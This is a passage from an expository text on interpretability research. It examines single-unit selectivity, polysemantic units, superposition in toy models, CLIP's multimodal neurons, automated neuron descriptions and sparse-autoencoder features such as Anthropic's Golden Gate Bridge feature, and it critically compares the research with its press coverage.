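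*What One Neuron Knows*, a newsletter article on the study, reported that removing "a single unit" reduced trees by 53.3 percent, but the team had removed 20 units. It also said that the classifier's accuracy fell "an average of 53 percent", when it had fallen *to* 53.0 percent. The article compared the finding with the Halle Berry neuron and raised the question of whether large language models had one too. It also cautioned that many units match no familiar concept.

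### Training a network to have fewer selective units

Switching off a unit in a finished network is a little like taking a part out of a machine that someone designed around it. If the machine stops, it needed the part, but another design might have worked without it. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity Considered Harmful*, therefore changed the training itself. They added the selectivity index to the quantity that training makes as small as possible:

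loss = classification error − α · (average selectivity index)

When α is negative, selectivity adds to the loss, so training reduces it, while a positive α has the opposite effect. The researchers averaged the index over the units in each layer and then over the layers, so that large layers would not dominate. They left out the output layer, whose units have to be selective. They trained each version 20 times from different random starting weights.

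| Network and pictures | Reduction in selectivity | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, Tiny ImageNet | 1.6 times | Up 2.0 points |
| ResNet18, Tiny ImageNet | 3 times | No clear change |
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | 2.5 times | None |
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | About 20 times | Down about 2 points |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 5 times | Down 0.5 points |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 10 times | Down about 1 point |

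With a penalty on selectivity, the best accuracy on Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, was 53.6 percent, compared with 51.6 percent without the penalty. Even the smallest increase in selectivity that the researchers tried lowered accuracy, and the largest brought it down to about 25 percent. These networks can therefore do well with much less selectivity than they normally develop.

A network could avoid the penalty by rotating its selective directions so that each was a mixture of units and no single unit looked selective. To check for this, Leavitt and Morcos searched for the combinations of units with the highest possible selectivity. Outside the last two convolutional layers, these combinations also became less selective as the penalty grew, so selectivity hadn't simply moved from single units into mixtures. In the last two convolutional layers, close to the output, the highest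 possible selectivity stayed about the same, so directions that separated the classes survived even though the single units had become less selective.

Meta AI (2020), as Facebook's laboratory is now called, asked in a public post whether selectivity was like part of a car's engine or part of its exhaust. The post says that if networks without cat neurons recognise cats just as well, "we shouldn't try to understand DNNs [deep neural networks] by focusing on cat neurons". It also reports a more mixed result than the word "harmful" suggests, because networks with less selectivity coped better with blurred and noisy pictures but were easier to fool with deliberately altered ones.

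The advice doesn't follow from the experiment, because a network with cat neurons may still use them to recognise cats even if another network can learn to do so without them. Removing units is the more relevant test for an ordinary network, and Bau's results show that removing the right ones can destroy its ability to recognise a scene. Training with the penalty tests whether good performance requires selective units, and in these image classifiers it mostly doesn't.

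### Early training, and larger models

Meta AI asked in its post why networks develop selective units if they can do without them. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) offers a partial answer. In the early and middle layers, selectivity rose sharply during the first few passes through the training pictures and then fell. Removing selective units during that period did much more damage than removing them later. The study concludes that the selective units in a finished network are largely left over from a time when they helped it to learn. If so, DeepMind tested them after they had made most of their contribution to learning. But since Leavitt and Morcos suppressed selectivity throughout training with little harm to performance, networks seem to have other ways to learn during that early period.

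Other kinds of selectivity may matter more than selectivity for classes. In a 2018 study of units that respond to edges at a particular angle, Ukita found that removing the most selective ones from the early layers of an image network did more damage than removing less selective ones. In language networks of the same period, Dalvi and colleagues found that removing the units most useful for identifying parts of speech and meanings hurt performance on those tasks more than removing the least useful. Some properties of language depended on a few units, while others were spread across many.

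All these networks were small by 2026 standards, and most only classified images. Even among them, the size of the effect varied with the dataset, layer and training method, so the results are a weak basis for predicting how much single units matter in a large language model.

Research on larger models has also widened the meaning of "unit". In 2025, Oikarinen and colleagues used it for any part of a network that yields one number for each input, including a direction or a feature that a sparse autoencoder learns. A researcher can set any of these to zero, as Morcos and colleagues did with neurons, but redundancy would complicate the result in the same way.

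## Units that respond to several unrelated things

A unit labelled "bed" or "snow" may also respond to things the label leaves out. The standard example comes from InceptionV1, an image classifier also called GoogLeNet. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, report that one of its hidden units responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. They call units that respond to several unrelated things polysemantic.

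The observation was a few years old by then. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* traces it to a 2016 paper by Nguyen and colleagues and notes that neuroscientists usually call it "mixed selectivity".

### How the cat-and-car unit came to light

*Feature Visualization* (2017) had already described the unit, number 55 in a layer called mixed4e. The article used activation maximisation, which normally produces one image, so a unit with several roles may show only one of them. To get around the problem, the researchers computed several images x₁, x₂, … at once and rewarded them for being different. In simplified form, they maximised

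Σₖ a(xₖ) − λ Σⱼ≠ₖ s(xⱼ, xₖ)

Here a(xₖ) is the unit's activation for image k, s measures how similar two images are in style, and λ sets the strength of the penalty for similarity. For unit 55, the resulting images showed cats, foxes and cars.

The same method corrected the description of another unit. Its single computed image looked like the top of a dog's head, with two eyes. Some of the varied images had no eyes, which suggested that the unit mostly responded to the texture of fur. Photographs from the dataset supported this, including one of a spoon with a colour and texture similar to dog fur.

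Pushing the images to differ from one another can add things that have nothing to do with the unit. It is best to check the images against photographs, as the article did.

Olah and colleagues do not think cats and cars share some subtle property that activates unit 55, because the computed images contain a cat's eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, rather than something common to all three. This is reasonable evidence, but neither publication reports how often each kind of picture activates the unit. Their descriptions also differ slightly, since the 2017 article mentions foxes and the 2020 essay mentions cat legs instead.

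### The case for studying single units anyway

*Feature Visualization* concluded that neurons are "not necessarily the right semantic units" for understanding networks. Yet *Zoom In* largely defends examining them closely. Olah and colleagues wrote that after thousands of hours studying individual neurons, they believed that most neurons, or in some cases other directions, are understandable. Their best example is a family of units in an early layer of InceptionV1 that respond to curves with a radius of about 60 pixels, each responding most strongly to curves at a different angle. The essay offers seven kinds of evidence that these units detect curves.

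| Evidence | What the researchers found |
|---|---|
| Computed images | Images that maximise a unit's activation contain curves |
| Photographs | The strongest activations come from curves at the expected angle, and moderate ones from less perfect curves |
| Artificial curves | The units respond near the expected angle, but not strongly to straight lines or sharp corners |
| Rotated photographs | As a curve turns, one unit's activation falls and the next unit's rises |
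| Incoming weights | The weights combine simpler line and curve detectors along the shape of a curve |
| Later units | Units for circles, spirals and other curved shapes use the curve units as expected |
| Handmade weights | A curve detector with weights set by hand behaves much like the original |

This evidence goes far beyond the pictures that activate the units most. The artificial curves test what does not activate the units, and the weights show how the network computes the response and where the response goes next. The handmade version is especially convincing, because a mistaken explanation of the weights would probably not have produced a working curve detector. But the essay doesn't count misses and false alarms, and Olah and colleagues acknowledge that the units may rarely or weakly respond to something else.

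Close study can also reveal units that nobody would have thought to look for. Some early units in InceptionV1 respond to fine detail on one side and a smooth area on the other, which helps to find the edge of an object against a blurred background. Google's researchers would have missed these units with the method they used to find their cat unit, which was to choose a category and search for the unit that fitted it best.

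The essay treats polysemantic units as a serious obstacle to this kind of work. If two connected units have five meanings each, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections, which a researcher can't examine separately.

### Directions that don't line up with units

A unit can be polysemantic even if the layer has enough units to give each concept its own. For example, a layer with two units might represent a cat as (1, 1) and a car as (1, −1). Unit 1 has an activation of 1 for both, so on its own it looks like a cat-and-car unit. The two representations differ only in unit 2, which has an activation of 1 for a cat and −1 for a car.

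The two directions are perpendicular, because 1 · 1 + 1 · (−1) = 0, and this means that neither concept interferes with the other. If a picture contains both, the activations add up to (2, 0). A later layer can recover each concept exactly:

cat = (a₁ + a₂)/2 = 1 and car = (a₁ − a₂)/2 = 1

As with the lamp and dog units, mixing the concepts loses no information, and turning the axes by 45 degrees would give one axis for cats and another for cars. Here the unit looks confusing only because the researcher describes the layer in terms of its units. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar rotation to show that polysemantic units alone don't reveal how much a layer has packed into its space.

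### More concepts than units

The other reason is a shortage of units. A plane has room for only two perpendicular directions, so if two units have to represent three concepts, some of the directions must overlap. The best arrangement for three equally important concepts is to place them 120 degrees apart:

cat = (1, 0), car = (−0.5, 0.87), lamp = (−0.5, −0.87)

To read off a concept, a later layer multiplies each activation by the matching component of that concept's direction, adds the products, and changes negative sums to zero. A cat gives 1 on the cat direction and −0.5 on each of the other two, so the final readings are 1, 0 and 0.

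| Picture contains | Units 1 and 2 | Cat reading | Car reading | Lamp reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Car | −0.5, 0.87 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Lamp | −0.5, −0.87 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Cat and car | 0.5, 0.87 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| All three | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each concept is read correctly when it occurs alone. When a cat and a car occur together, each reading is half what it should be. If the car has a strength of 0.4 instead of 1, the reading for the cat is 0.8 and the reading for the car is 0. When all three concepts occur at full strength, the activations are the same as for an empty picture, so no later layer could distinguish the two cases.

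This way of representing more concepts than there are dimensions is called superposition. No rotation can undo it, because three concepts can't each have their own axis in a plane.

With more units, overlaps can be much smaller. A layer with n units has only n perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with n. For d directions of length 1 in m dimensions, Shi and colleagues give a lower limit on the largest overlap between any two:

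√((d − m) / (m(d − 1)))

For three directions in a plane, this is 0.5, equal to the overlap in the triangle. For 1,000 directions in 500 dimensions, it is about 0.03. But small overlaps add up. In the best arrangement, the squared overlaps between each concept and the other 999 sum to 1. If all of them were active at once with random signs, the interference would therefore typically be as large as the signal. If only one in a hundred were active, it would be about a tenth as large. Superposition therefore works best when most concepts are inactive most of the time.

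*Zoom In* describes a possible example in a real network. A unit in one layer of InceptionV1 detects cars by responding to windows above wheels. The next layer spreads the information about cars over several units that mainly respond to dogs, rather than keeping it in a separate car unit. Olah and colleagues suggested that this saves units and does little harm as long as cars and dogs rarely appear together.

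The example shows that the network could separate cars from dogs before it mixed them. It doesn't show that the layer had too few units for its concepts, because cars would also be spread over several units if the layer's directions for concepts didn't line up with single units. To distinguish the two explanations, a researcher would need to know how many concepts the layer represents.

### The toy models

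Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, avoided this problem by inventing the data. The team, mostly from the AI company Anthropic, trained very small networks on lists of numbers. Each number stood for a feature, their term for a property of the input such as "contains a floppy ear". A feature was zero with probability S and otherwise had a random value between 0 and 1. The network had to squeeze n features into m dimensions and then restore them:

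h = Wx and x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

ReLU is the name of the common function that turns negative numbers into zero. Each column of W is the direction of one feature, so the researchers could see exactly how the network had stored it. Training minimised the squared errors, multiplied by the importance Iᵢ of each feature:

loss = Σᵢ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

Without the ReLU, the network always kept the m most important features and dropped the rest. With it, the result depended on how rare the features were. In one example with five features and two dimensions, the network stored only two features when all of them were usually present. When each was absent 80 percent of the time, it stored four as two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90 percent, it stored all five in the shape of a pentagon.

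Shi and colleagues work out a simpler case that shows why rarity matters so much. Suppose a layer has only one dimension, and two features are each present independently with probability p. The network can store one feature and always treat the other as absent, which gives an average squared error of p. Or it can store both, one as 1 and the other as −1. The two then cancel out when both are present, which happens with probability p² and causes two errors, so the average squared error is 2p². Storing both reduces the error from 0.05 to 0.005 if p is 5 percent, but increases it if p is above 50 percent.

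In the experiments, as features became rarer, the network switched abruptly from dropping a feature, or giving it its own dimension, to storing it in superposition. The researchers compared this to a phase change, such as water freezing.

### Why some layers favour single units

The individual hidden units in the network above are not special. If O is any rotation, replacing W with OW rotates all the stored directions but leaves the output unchanged, because (OW)ᵀ(OW) = WᵀW. It therefore makes little sense to ask what a single unit in this network means.

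That changes when the hidden layer has its own ReLU. In the two-unit example, a ReLU would turn the car's (1, −1) into (1, 0). A cat and a car together would give (2, 0), the same as a car of double strength, so the network could no longer detect the cat. If each concept had its own unit, the pair would give (1, 1), and the ReLU would leave both values unchanged. A function that acts on each unit separately can therefore favour directions that line up with units. Elhage and colleagues call such a set of axes a privileged basis.

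This may help explain two results that seem to conflict. In the rotation test, AlexNet's units matched human concepts better than random directions did, but Bolukbasi and colleagues found that BERT's units looked no more meaningful than random directions. AlexNet applies a ReLU to its units. Bolukbasi and colleagues studied numbers in the running list that BERT passes from layer to layer, where Elhage and colleagues would not expect single units to be special.

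The researchers then trained networks on ten features of decreasing importance, with a ReLU on a hidden layer of five units. For each level of rarity, they trained 1,000 networks and reported the one with the lowest error.

| How often each feature was present | Units with one feature | Shared units | Features stored |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% or more | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| 20–50% | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| 15% | 2 | 3 | 7 |
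| 12% | 1 | 4 | 7 |
| 5–8% | 0 | 5 | 8 |
| 4% or less | 0 | 5 | 10 |

The most important features kept their own units longest. In the last row, each feature corresponded to a different pair of units, and five units form exactly ten pairs.

This network did not really need the ReLU in its hidden layer and tended to bypass it. The team therefore gave another network a task that requires one, computing the absolute values of 100 features with 40 units. A feature normally takes two units, one for positive values and one for negative. When features were rare enough, however, the network handled more of them by sharing units. At intermediate levels of rarity, some units responded to a single feature and others to several, as in real networks. Many of the shared units had a large weight for one feature and smaller weights for others.

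### From toy models to real networks

Researchers at Redwood Research, DeepMind and OpenAI reproduced the basic results, so superposition in these small networks is not in doubt. But the experiments assume there are many rare features to represent. Elhage and colleagues wrote that it was "very unclear what to generalize to real networks", and thought the neat geometric shapes might be partly specific to their models. The details also depend on design choices, since Redwood found the pattern of phase changes looked quite different with other activation functions.

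Elhage and colleagues' main evidence for real networks was that the toy models fit what researchers had already seen. For example, InceptionV1 has more polysemantic units in its later layers, which respond to more complex and therefore rarer things. This supports the hypothesis, but other explanations could fit the same facts.

Researchers still disagree about how strong the evidence for superposition is. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) describes "ample evidence" of it in real systems. One example is the word "tie", whose list of numbers in a language model is approximately a sum of directions for topics such as clothing and competition records. Another is research that used sparse autoencoders to split the activity of the language models Pythia and Gemma into interpretable directions. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) argues that superposition in large language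 models is still a hypothesis, because such methods can find interpretable features even where there is no superposition.

The more cautious view seems right. A sparse autoencoder has to describe a layer as a sum of a few directions from a large set, so getting such a description is not strong evidence that the network uses it. Shi and colleagues also cite a 2026 study in which sparse autoencoders scored nearly as well as usual on several tests even though their directions had barely moved from random starting values.

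There are also proposed explanations of polysemantic units other than superposition. In 2024 Lecomte and colleagues showed that a unit can become polysemantic even when the network has enough units for all its features. According to *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025), this can happen because a unit's random starting weights place it close to several concepts. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) lists noise and a penalty that favours sparse activity as other possible causes.

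Finding that units are still polysemantic in a larger network would not distinguish between these explanations. In the toy models, doubling the number of dimensions doubled the number of features that the network stored, as long as there were many more features than dimensions, so a larger network could still share units among features.

Some units may only appear to have several meanings. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) studied units in language models that respond to both meanings of a word such as "bank". It compared pairs of sentences that shared a word but not its meaning with pairs that shared a meaning but not the word. The active units overlapped more when the sentences shared a word. Most of the shared units were responding to the word itself, and the study attributed only a small remainder to superposition. A unit that responds to the word "bank" has one simple role, even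 though a person who sorts its examples by meaning will find two meanings. But this explanation can't account for a unit that responds to photographs of both cats and cars.

The number of shared units also depends on how researchers count them. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* selected the 30 percent of units in the language model GPT-2 that were most active for each category of text. The sets for positive and negative film reviews overlapped by more than 60 percent, while two random sets of that size would overlap by about 30 percent. Some of the additional overlap may come from units that respond to film reviews in general, or to common words, and these would appear in both sets without having two unrelated meanings.

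### What "cat neuron" can leave out

Many shared units in the toy models had one main feature and several weaker ones, so their strongest activations came almost entirely from the main one. For example, a unit's activations might be spread evenly from 0 to 1 for cats and from 0 to 0.4 for cars. In a collection of 100 cat pictures and 1,000 car pictures, about 60 pictures would activate it above 0.4, all of them of cats, but about 80 cat pictures and 500 car pictures would activate it above 0.2. A gallery of the top 50 pictures would make the unit look like a perfect cat neuron, even though most of the pictures that activate it above 0.2 show cars.

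Similarly, the nine pictures that most activated the face unit of Yosinski and colleagues all showed people, although the faces of cats and lions also activated it. The broader label "faces" covers all of these, but no such label covers everything the cat-and-car unit responds to.

Google's cat unit may also have had other roles. Le and colleagues did not report which pictures caused its false alarms. Those pictures could have shown random clutter, other furry animals, or something unrelated that the unit also helped to represent.

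## Later single-concept stories, from the Spider-Man neuron to the Golden Gate Bridge feature

AI companies continued to announce single concepts inside their networks despite doubts about single units. In 2021 OpenAI presented a "Spider-Man" neuron, and in 2023 it published a short written description of each of 307,200 units in a language model. The Golden Gate Bridge "feature" that Anthropic presented in 2024 was a direction rather than a single unit. Anthropic's researchers had turned to directions because so many single units seemed to have no clear meaning.

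### The Spider-Man neuron

CLIP, which OpenAI released in early 2021, has one network for pictures and one for text. OpenAI trained them together to match pictures from the internet with the text that came with them. Captions often name people and places, so the picture network benefits from learning more than shapes.

In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) reported units near the end of the picture network that respond to the same subject in photographs, drawings and writing. Unit 244 responds to photographs of Spider-Man in costume, to comics, to real spiders and to a picture of the word "spider". For comparison, the researchers showed a unit from InceptionV1 that responds to photographs of faces but hardly at all to drawings of faces or to text.

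The public announcement, OpenAI's *Multimodal neurons*, described the Spider-Man unit as "bearing a remarkable resemblance" to the Halle Berry neuron. Both respond to photographs, drawings and a written word. But the Berry unit did not respond to Catwoman when someone else wore the costume, whereas the Spider-Man unit also responds to spiders, so it seems to represent a theme rather than a person.

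Goh and colleagues write that their units might sound like grandmother neurons but also respond, more weakly, to associated things. They add that calling the units "concept neurons" might encourage people to read too much into them, and prefer to compare the units to topics. They also note that CLIP has no specific unit for the vast majority of people it recognises and represents them with combinations of units.

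Goh and colleagues were less careful in quoting Quian Quiroga, who told New Scientist in 2005 that the human cells showed a transformation from visual shapes to "conceptual memory-related information". They shortened this to "conceptual information" and explained in a note that the part about memory was less relevant to them. This left out the main reason to think that the human cells do a different job from units in an image network.

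The Decoder's headline, *OpenAI discovers AI neuron previously known only from humans*, went further by suggesting that CLIP contains a human type of cell. The researchers had compared only what human cells and CLIP's units respond to.

### Beyond the strongest activations

To see how common such units were, the researchers checked a sample of 50 from the layer. They considered 76 percent interpretable and 18 percent polysemantic, and could not interpret the other 6 percent. Because the sample was small, the true share of interpretable units could be anywhere from 64 to 88 percent. The researchers also relied on computed images and on the pictures and words that activated each unit most, and top-activating examples had proved misleading for BERT.

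The researchers examined a few units much more thoroughly. For a unit that responds to Donald Trump, they collected about 650 pictures from across its full range of activations, and someone sorted them into categories without seeing the activations. Over 90 percent of the pictures that activated the unit by more than 30 standard deviations were related to Trump. Pictures of people who had worked with him, such as Mike Pence, produced weaker activations.

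This method measures precision at each level of activation, but not how many pictures of Trump the unit misses. Most pictures produce an activation near zero, so any missed pictures of Trump would be hard to find among them. The researchers pointed this out and added a second test. They searched the internet for photographs of particular politicians and other public figures giving speeches, then compared the unit's typical response to each person.

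Another unit, which responds to Africa, shows why the whole range of activations matters. It responds to the word "Ghana" more than to any other country's name. Its strongest activations came from flags, country names and other national symbols, but its medium activations, which are much more common, seemed to have more to do with people's ethnicity. Someone who looked only at the pictures that activate it most would call it a unit for an African region and miss that it often responds to what people look like.

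CLIP's units also affect what it does. Goh and colleagues gave the network a blank picture, artificially raised the activation of a unit for an emotion, and found that the score for the matching emotion word rose. OpenAI also wrote that "forcing the finance neuron to fire" could make CLIP classify a dog as a piggy bank. That unit responds to piggy banks and dollar signs, and the researchers activated it by writing dollar signs on the picture, which changes the activations of many other units too. When they added "$$$" to 1,000 photographs, CLIP classified 36 percent of them as piggy banks. When they added the word "trash", it classified 95 percent as waste containers. These tests show that CLIP relies heavily on writing, but they don't isolate the effect of one unit.

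Not every concept has its own unit. OpenAI noted that CLIP can often tell that a photograph was taken in San Francisco, and sometimes in which neighbourhood, but the researchers could not find a San Francisco neuron. They suspected that a direction, or something more complicated, held the information. Few announcements of this kind report a failed search, and this one is useful evidence against treating a list of labelled units as a list of everything a network can recognise.

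### A label for every unit in GPT-2 XL

Studying units by hand takes too long for large models, so Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, used OpenAI's GPT-4 to describe the units of GPT-2 XL, a much smaller language model from 2019. As *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) explains, GPT-4 is first given passages that activate a unit and writes a short description of what they have in common. Given only the description and some text, it then predicts how strongly the unit will respond to each token (a word or part of a word).

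The score is the correlation between the predicted activations sᵢ and the real ones aᵢ:

r = Σ(aᵢ − ā)(sᵢ − s̄) / √(Σ(aᵢ − ā)² · Σ(sᵢ − s̄)²)

Here ā and s̄ are the averages. A score of 1 means the predictions rise and fall exactly in step with the real activations, and 0 means they are unrelated.

This was an advance on galleries of top examples, because a description's predictions can be tested and found wrong. OpenAI's announcement of the same name reported that the "vast majority" of the descriptions scored poorly and that GPT-4 wrote worse ones than people did. Over 1,000 of the 307,200 units had a description that scored at least 0.8, but OpenAI called most of these units "not very interesting".

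The title makes a stronger claim than the findings support, and most of the press coverage was more cautious. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Tool Attempts To Explain Language Models' Behaviors* quoted the researcher Jeff Wu, who said that many units "activate on five or six different things" with no discernible pattern. The Decoder's headline, *OpenAI tests whether GPT-4 can explain how AI works*, presented the claim as a question. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI is using GPT-4 to explain the behavior of large language models* (2023) has a more confident headline, but its second paragraph calls the tool "far from a finished article".

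### A stricter test of the best labels

Roughly 1,700 descriptions, about 0.6 percent of the total, had scored at least 0.8. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) tested 300 of these in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*. For each one, they used another language model to write sentences containing words that fit the description, and checked whether the unit responded. They also searched a large collection of text for words that activated the unit, and checked whether those words fit the description.

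The units responded to only 64 percent of the words that fit their descriptions, and only 50 percent of the words they responded to fit those descriptions. One unit, described as "days of the week," responded to "Wednesday" in one sentence but not to "Thursday" in another, and it also responded in a sentence about Philadelphia. Among these 300 units, higher scores from GPT-4 were not associated with better results.

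Huang and colleagues use an example to show how a wrong description can get a perfect score. Suppose a unit responds only to "2000", and its description is "the years 2000 and 2001". GPT-4's score came from ten passages, five that activated the unit most and five chosen at random. The mistake can show up only if a random passage contains "2001". If one passage in 1,000 does, the chance of that is 1 − 0.999⁵, or about 0.5 percent. A test that deliberately includes "2001" finds the mistake. The research group EleutherAI also notes that this kind of scoring favours descriptions that are too broad.

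The stricter test has its own bias, because it counts any activation above zero as a response. OpenAI had claimed only that its best descriptions accounted for most of a unit's strongest activations, and a unit could meet that standard but fail the test. Still, readers who see the label "days of the week" will probably expect the unit to respond to Thursday.

Huang and colleagues also trained simple classifiers that used the activations of several units at once to recognise the words in a description. The table compares units with similar descriptions to units chosen at random. The score combines precision and sensitivity, and 1 is perfect.

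| Units combined | Units with similar descriptions | Random units |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.29 |
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.44 |
| 4 | 0.67 | 0.54 |
| 16 | 0.73 | 0.69 |

Sixteen random units did better than the single unit with the matching description. As with the sentiment neuron, information that one unit seems to hold is also available from many others.

To test whether the units affected the model's answers, the researchers swapped activations between sentences. GPT-2 XL might continue "The year after 2000 is" with "2001" and "The year after 2023 is" with "2024". If a unit carries the year, giving it its activation from the first sentence while the model processes the second should change the answer to "2001". They tried this on tasks involving numbers, verb tenses and places, choosing groups of units in three ways. Groups chosen by GPT-4's descriptions changed the answers about as often as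 random groups, except on tasks with numbers, where they changed them somewhat more often. Groups chosen because their activations matched the relevant words changed the answers far more often than either.

Groups of units in GPT-2 XL carry these concepts, but the descriptions were a poor guide to which units belonged to them. The effective groups contained hundreds of units, and the researchers found no task in which changing a single unit changed the answer. This is compatible with the sentiment neuron experiment because OpenAI held one unit at an extreme value for a whole text, whereas Huang and colleagues used ordinary values. Ordinary values are a better test of what the model normally relies on.

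### From units to directions

In October 2023 Anthropic proposed replacing units altogether. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, studied a very small language model with one layer of 512 units. One unit responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder to describe the layer's activity as a sum of directions from a learned set, or dictionary:

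x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

Here x is the list of the layer's activations for one token, b is a constant list, and each d is a direction of length 1. The strength f of each direction is zero or positive. The autoencoder computes the strengths from x with a weighted sum and a ReLU, and training adjusts its weights to minimise

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ)

where x̂ is the rebuilt list. The first term rewards accuracy and the second rewards using few directions. Anthropic calls each direction, together with its strength, a feature.

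In the previous section's example of three concepts in a plane, the activity for a car was (−0.5, 0.87). If the dictionary contains this direction, a strength of 1 is enough to rebuild the activity. If it contains only directions along the axes of the two units, rebuilding the activity takes strengths of 0.5 and 0.87, which add up to 1.37. The penalty therefore favours a dictionary with a direction for cars, provided that cars are common enough in the data, even though the autoencoder is given no labels for cars.

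The team's main dictionary had 4,096 features, eight times as many as the layer had units. One of the researchers rated features and units for how well a single explanation fitted them, without knowing which were which. The samples came from the whole range of activations, so a unit could not score well on its strongest examples alone. On a scale where anything above 8 seemed quite interpretable, the median was 12 for features and 0 for units, so the rater could not even guess what the typical unit represented.

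The difference is large, but the rater belonged to the team and rated only 162 features and units. Features also did better in an automatic test, though by a smaller margin. In that test, Anthropic's model Claude used descriptions of features and units to pick out the tokens that each made more likely. It was right 74 percent of the time for features and 58 percent for units, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

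Interpretable features are also less useful if they leave out part of what the layer does. Replacing the layer's activity with the autoencoder's version worsened the model's predictions 21 percent as much as removing the layer entirely. With 131,072 features, this fell to about 5 percent, but there were many more features to interpret.

*Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) independently applied the same idea, and Bricken and colleagues cite work on models with several layers as support for their own results.

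Anthropic publicly overstated the case against single units. Its *Decomposing language models into understandable components* stated that individual neurons "do not have consistent relationships to network behavior". That is true of many units, but the paper itself acknowledges that some appear to be basic interpretable parts.

### The five claims, applied to a feature

Bricken and colleagues tested a few features in detail, and their tests closely match the claims people make about "cat neurons". Their main example responds to text in Arabic script. They admit they picked features that were easy to test, since a computer can recognise Arabic letters but not, for example, text about fantasy games.

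The Arabic feature is clearly selective. Arabic script makes up only 0.13 percent of the training text but 81 percent of the tokens that activate the feature, so the feature's precision as a detector is 81 percent. Google's cat unit would probably have a precision of only a few percent when cats are rare. But the Arabic feature's precision rises from 25 percent when it is barely active to 98 percent when it is strongly active. It also misses some Arabic text, such as the common prefix "al-".

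The researchers also changed the feature's value to test its effect on the model. When they set it to zero, the model became worse at predicting Arabic text. When they gave the model the numbers from 1 to 10 and held the feature at a high value, the model produced Arabic script instead of continuing to count. OpenAI had reported only the second kind of test for the sentiment neuron.

Several other features also respond to Arabic script, including one that responds to "al-" where this one doesn't. There is stronger evidence that the feature doesn't correspond to any single unit. The unit whose activity matched it most closely responded to a mixture of languages, with Arabic a tiny part of it, so a search through single units would have missed the feature. A second model, trained from different random starting weights, had a very similar feature.

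### The Golden Gate Bridge feature

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, one of Anthropic's commercial models. They trained dictionaries of 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features on activity in the middle of the model. One feature responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and to pictures of it.

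Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude* described the Golden Gate Bridge feature as "a specific combination of neurons", which is much closer to the research than "a Golden Gate neuron" would have been. It is still a simplification, because the dictionaries describe the running list of numbers that the model passes from layer to layer, in which single entries have no special status. Anthropic also wrote of finding "millions of concepts" in "the 'mind' of Claude", although a feature counts as a concept only if someone can say what it represents.

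For about a day in May 2024, the public could talk to a version of Claude in which Anthropic had turned up the Golden Gate Bridge feature. The model kept bringing up the bridge. Willison (2024) posted a recipe from it that ended with a "chocolate covered Golden Gate Bridge experience". Anthropic stressed that it had not retrained the model or told it to talk about the bridge.

The Golden Gate Bridge demonstration is good evidence of causation, and more vivid than a table of correlations. It shows that raising the feature's activation makes Claude talk more about the bridge. But it can't show that Claude needs the feature to talk about the bridge, or that the feature has no other role. When the activation is raised far enough, the bridge dominates the output, so a weak second meaning might not be noticeable.

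*Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, welcomes the research but objects to naming a feature after its strongest examples. It warns that this gives "a false sense of security", because most of the time when the Golden Gate Bridge feature is active, the text has nothing to do with the bridge. One suggestion in the discussion below the essay was to ignore any activation under about half of the maximum. That would make the label more accurate, but the weak activations could still affect the model. The same objection applied to units, and it is a fair one, since the Arabic feature has 25 percent precision at low strength.

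Press coverage focused on what the method might make possible. GZERO Media wrote in *Looking inside the black box* that turning features on and off offered hope that companies would "soon have much more control" over their models. The New York Times podcast Hard Fork, in *Google Eats Rocks + A Win for A.I. Interpretability + Safety Vibe Check* (2024), called the experiment "a major breakthrough" in understanding how language models work. Making a chatbot keep bringing up a bridge is a crude form of control, and neither description mentions how much of the model the features leave unexplained.

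### Whether the features belong to the network

Unlike a unit, which is part of the network, a feature comes from an autoencoder, a second network that researchers train afterwards. A feature may therefore reflect the text or the autoencoder as much as the model. Bricken and colleagues tested this by shuffling their language model's weights, which destroyed what it had learned, and training an autoencoder on the shuffled model. Many of the resulting features still responded to a single token, such as "file". The researchers could not make much sense of the other features.

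So an interpretable feature is not by itself evidence that a model has learned anything. This worry is more serious after the 2026 study in which nearly random directions scored almost as well as trained ones. The best answer is evidence that changing a feature changes the model's output. The autoencoder is not trained on that output, so if turning up an Arabic feature produces Arabic text, the model must be using that direction in some way.

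The features also depend on the size of the dictionary. A small dictionary for the small model had one feature for base64, a way of writing computer data as letters and digits, and a larger dictionary had three. One of the larger dictionaries had over a hundred features that responded mainly to the word "the" in different contexts. A larger dictionary might likewise divide the Golden Gate Bridge feature into several. Bricken and colleagues left open whether models consist of features or whether features are only a convenient description.

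This weakens the claim that features are the natural parts of a network, but not the claim that they are useful. A city can be a dot on one map and a hundred streets on a more detailed one, and both maps can be accurate. Similarly, the number of features found at one level of detail doesn't establish how many parts the network has.

### What still speaks for single units

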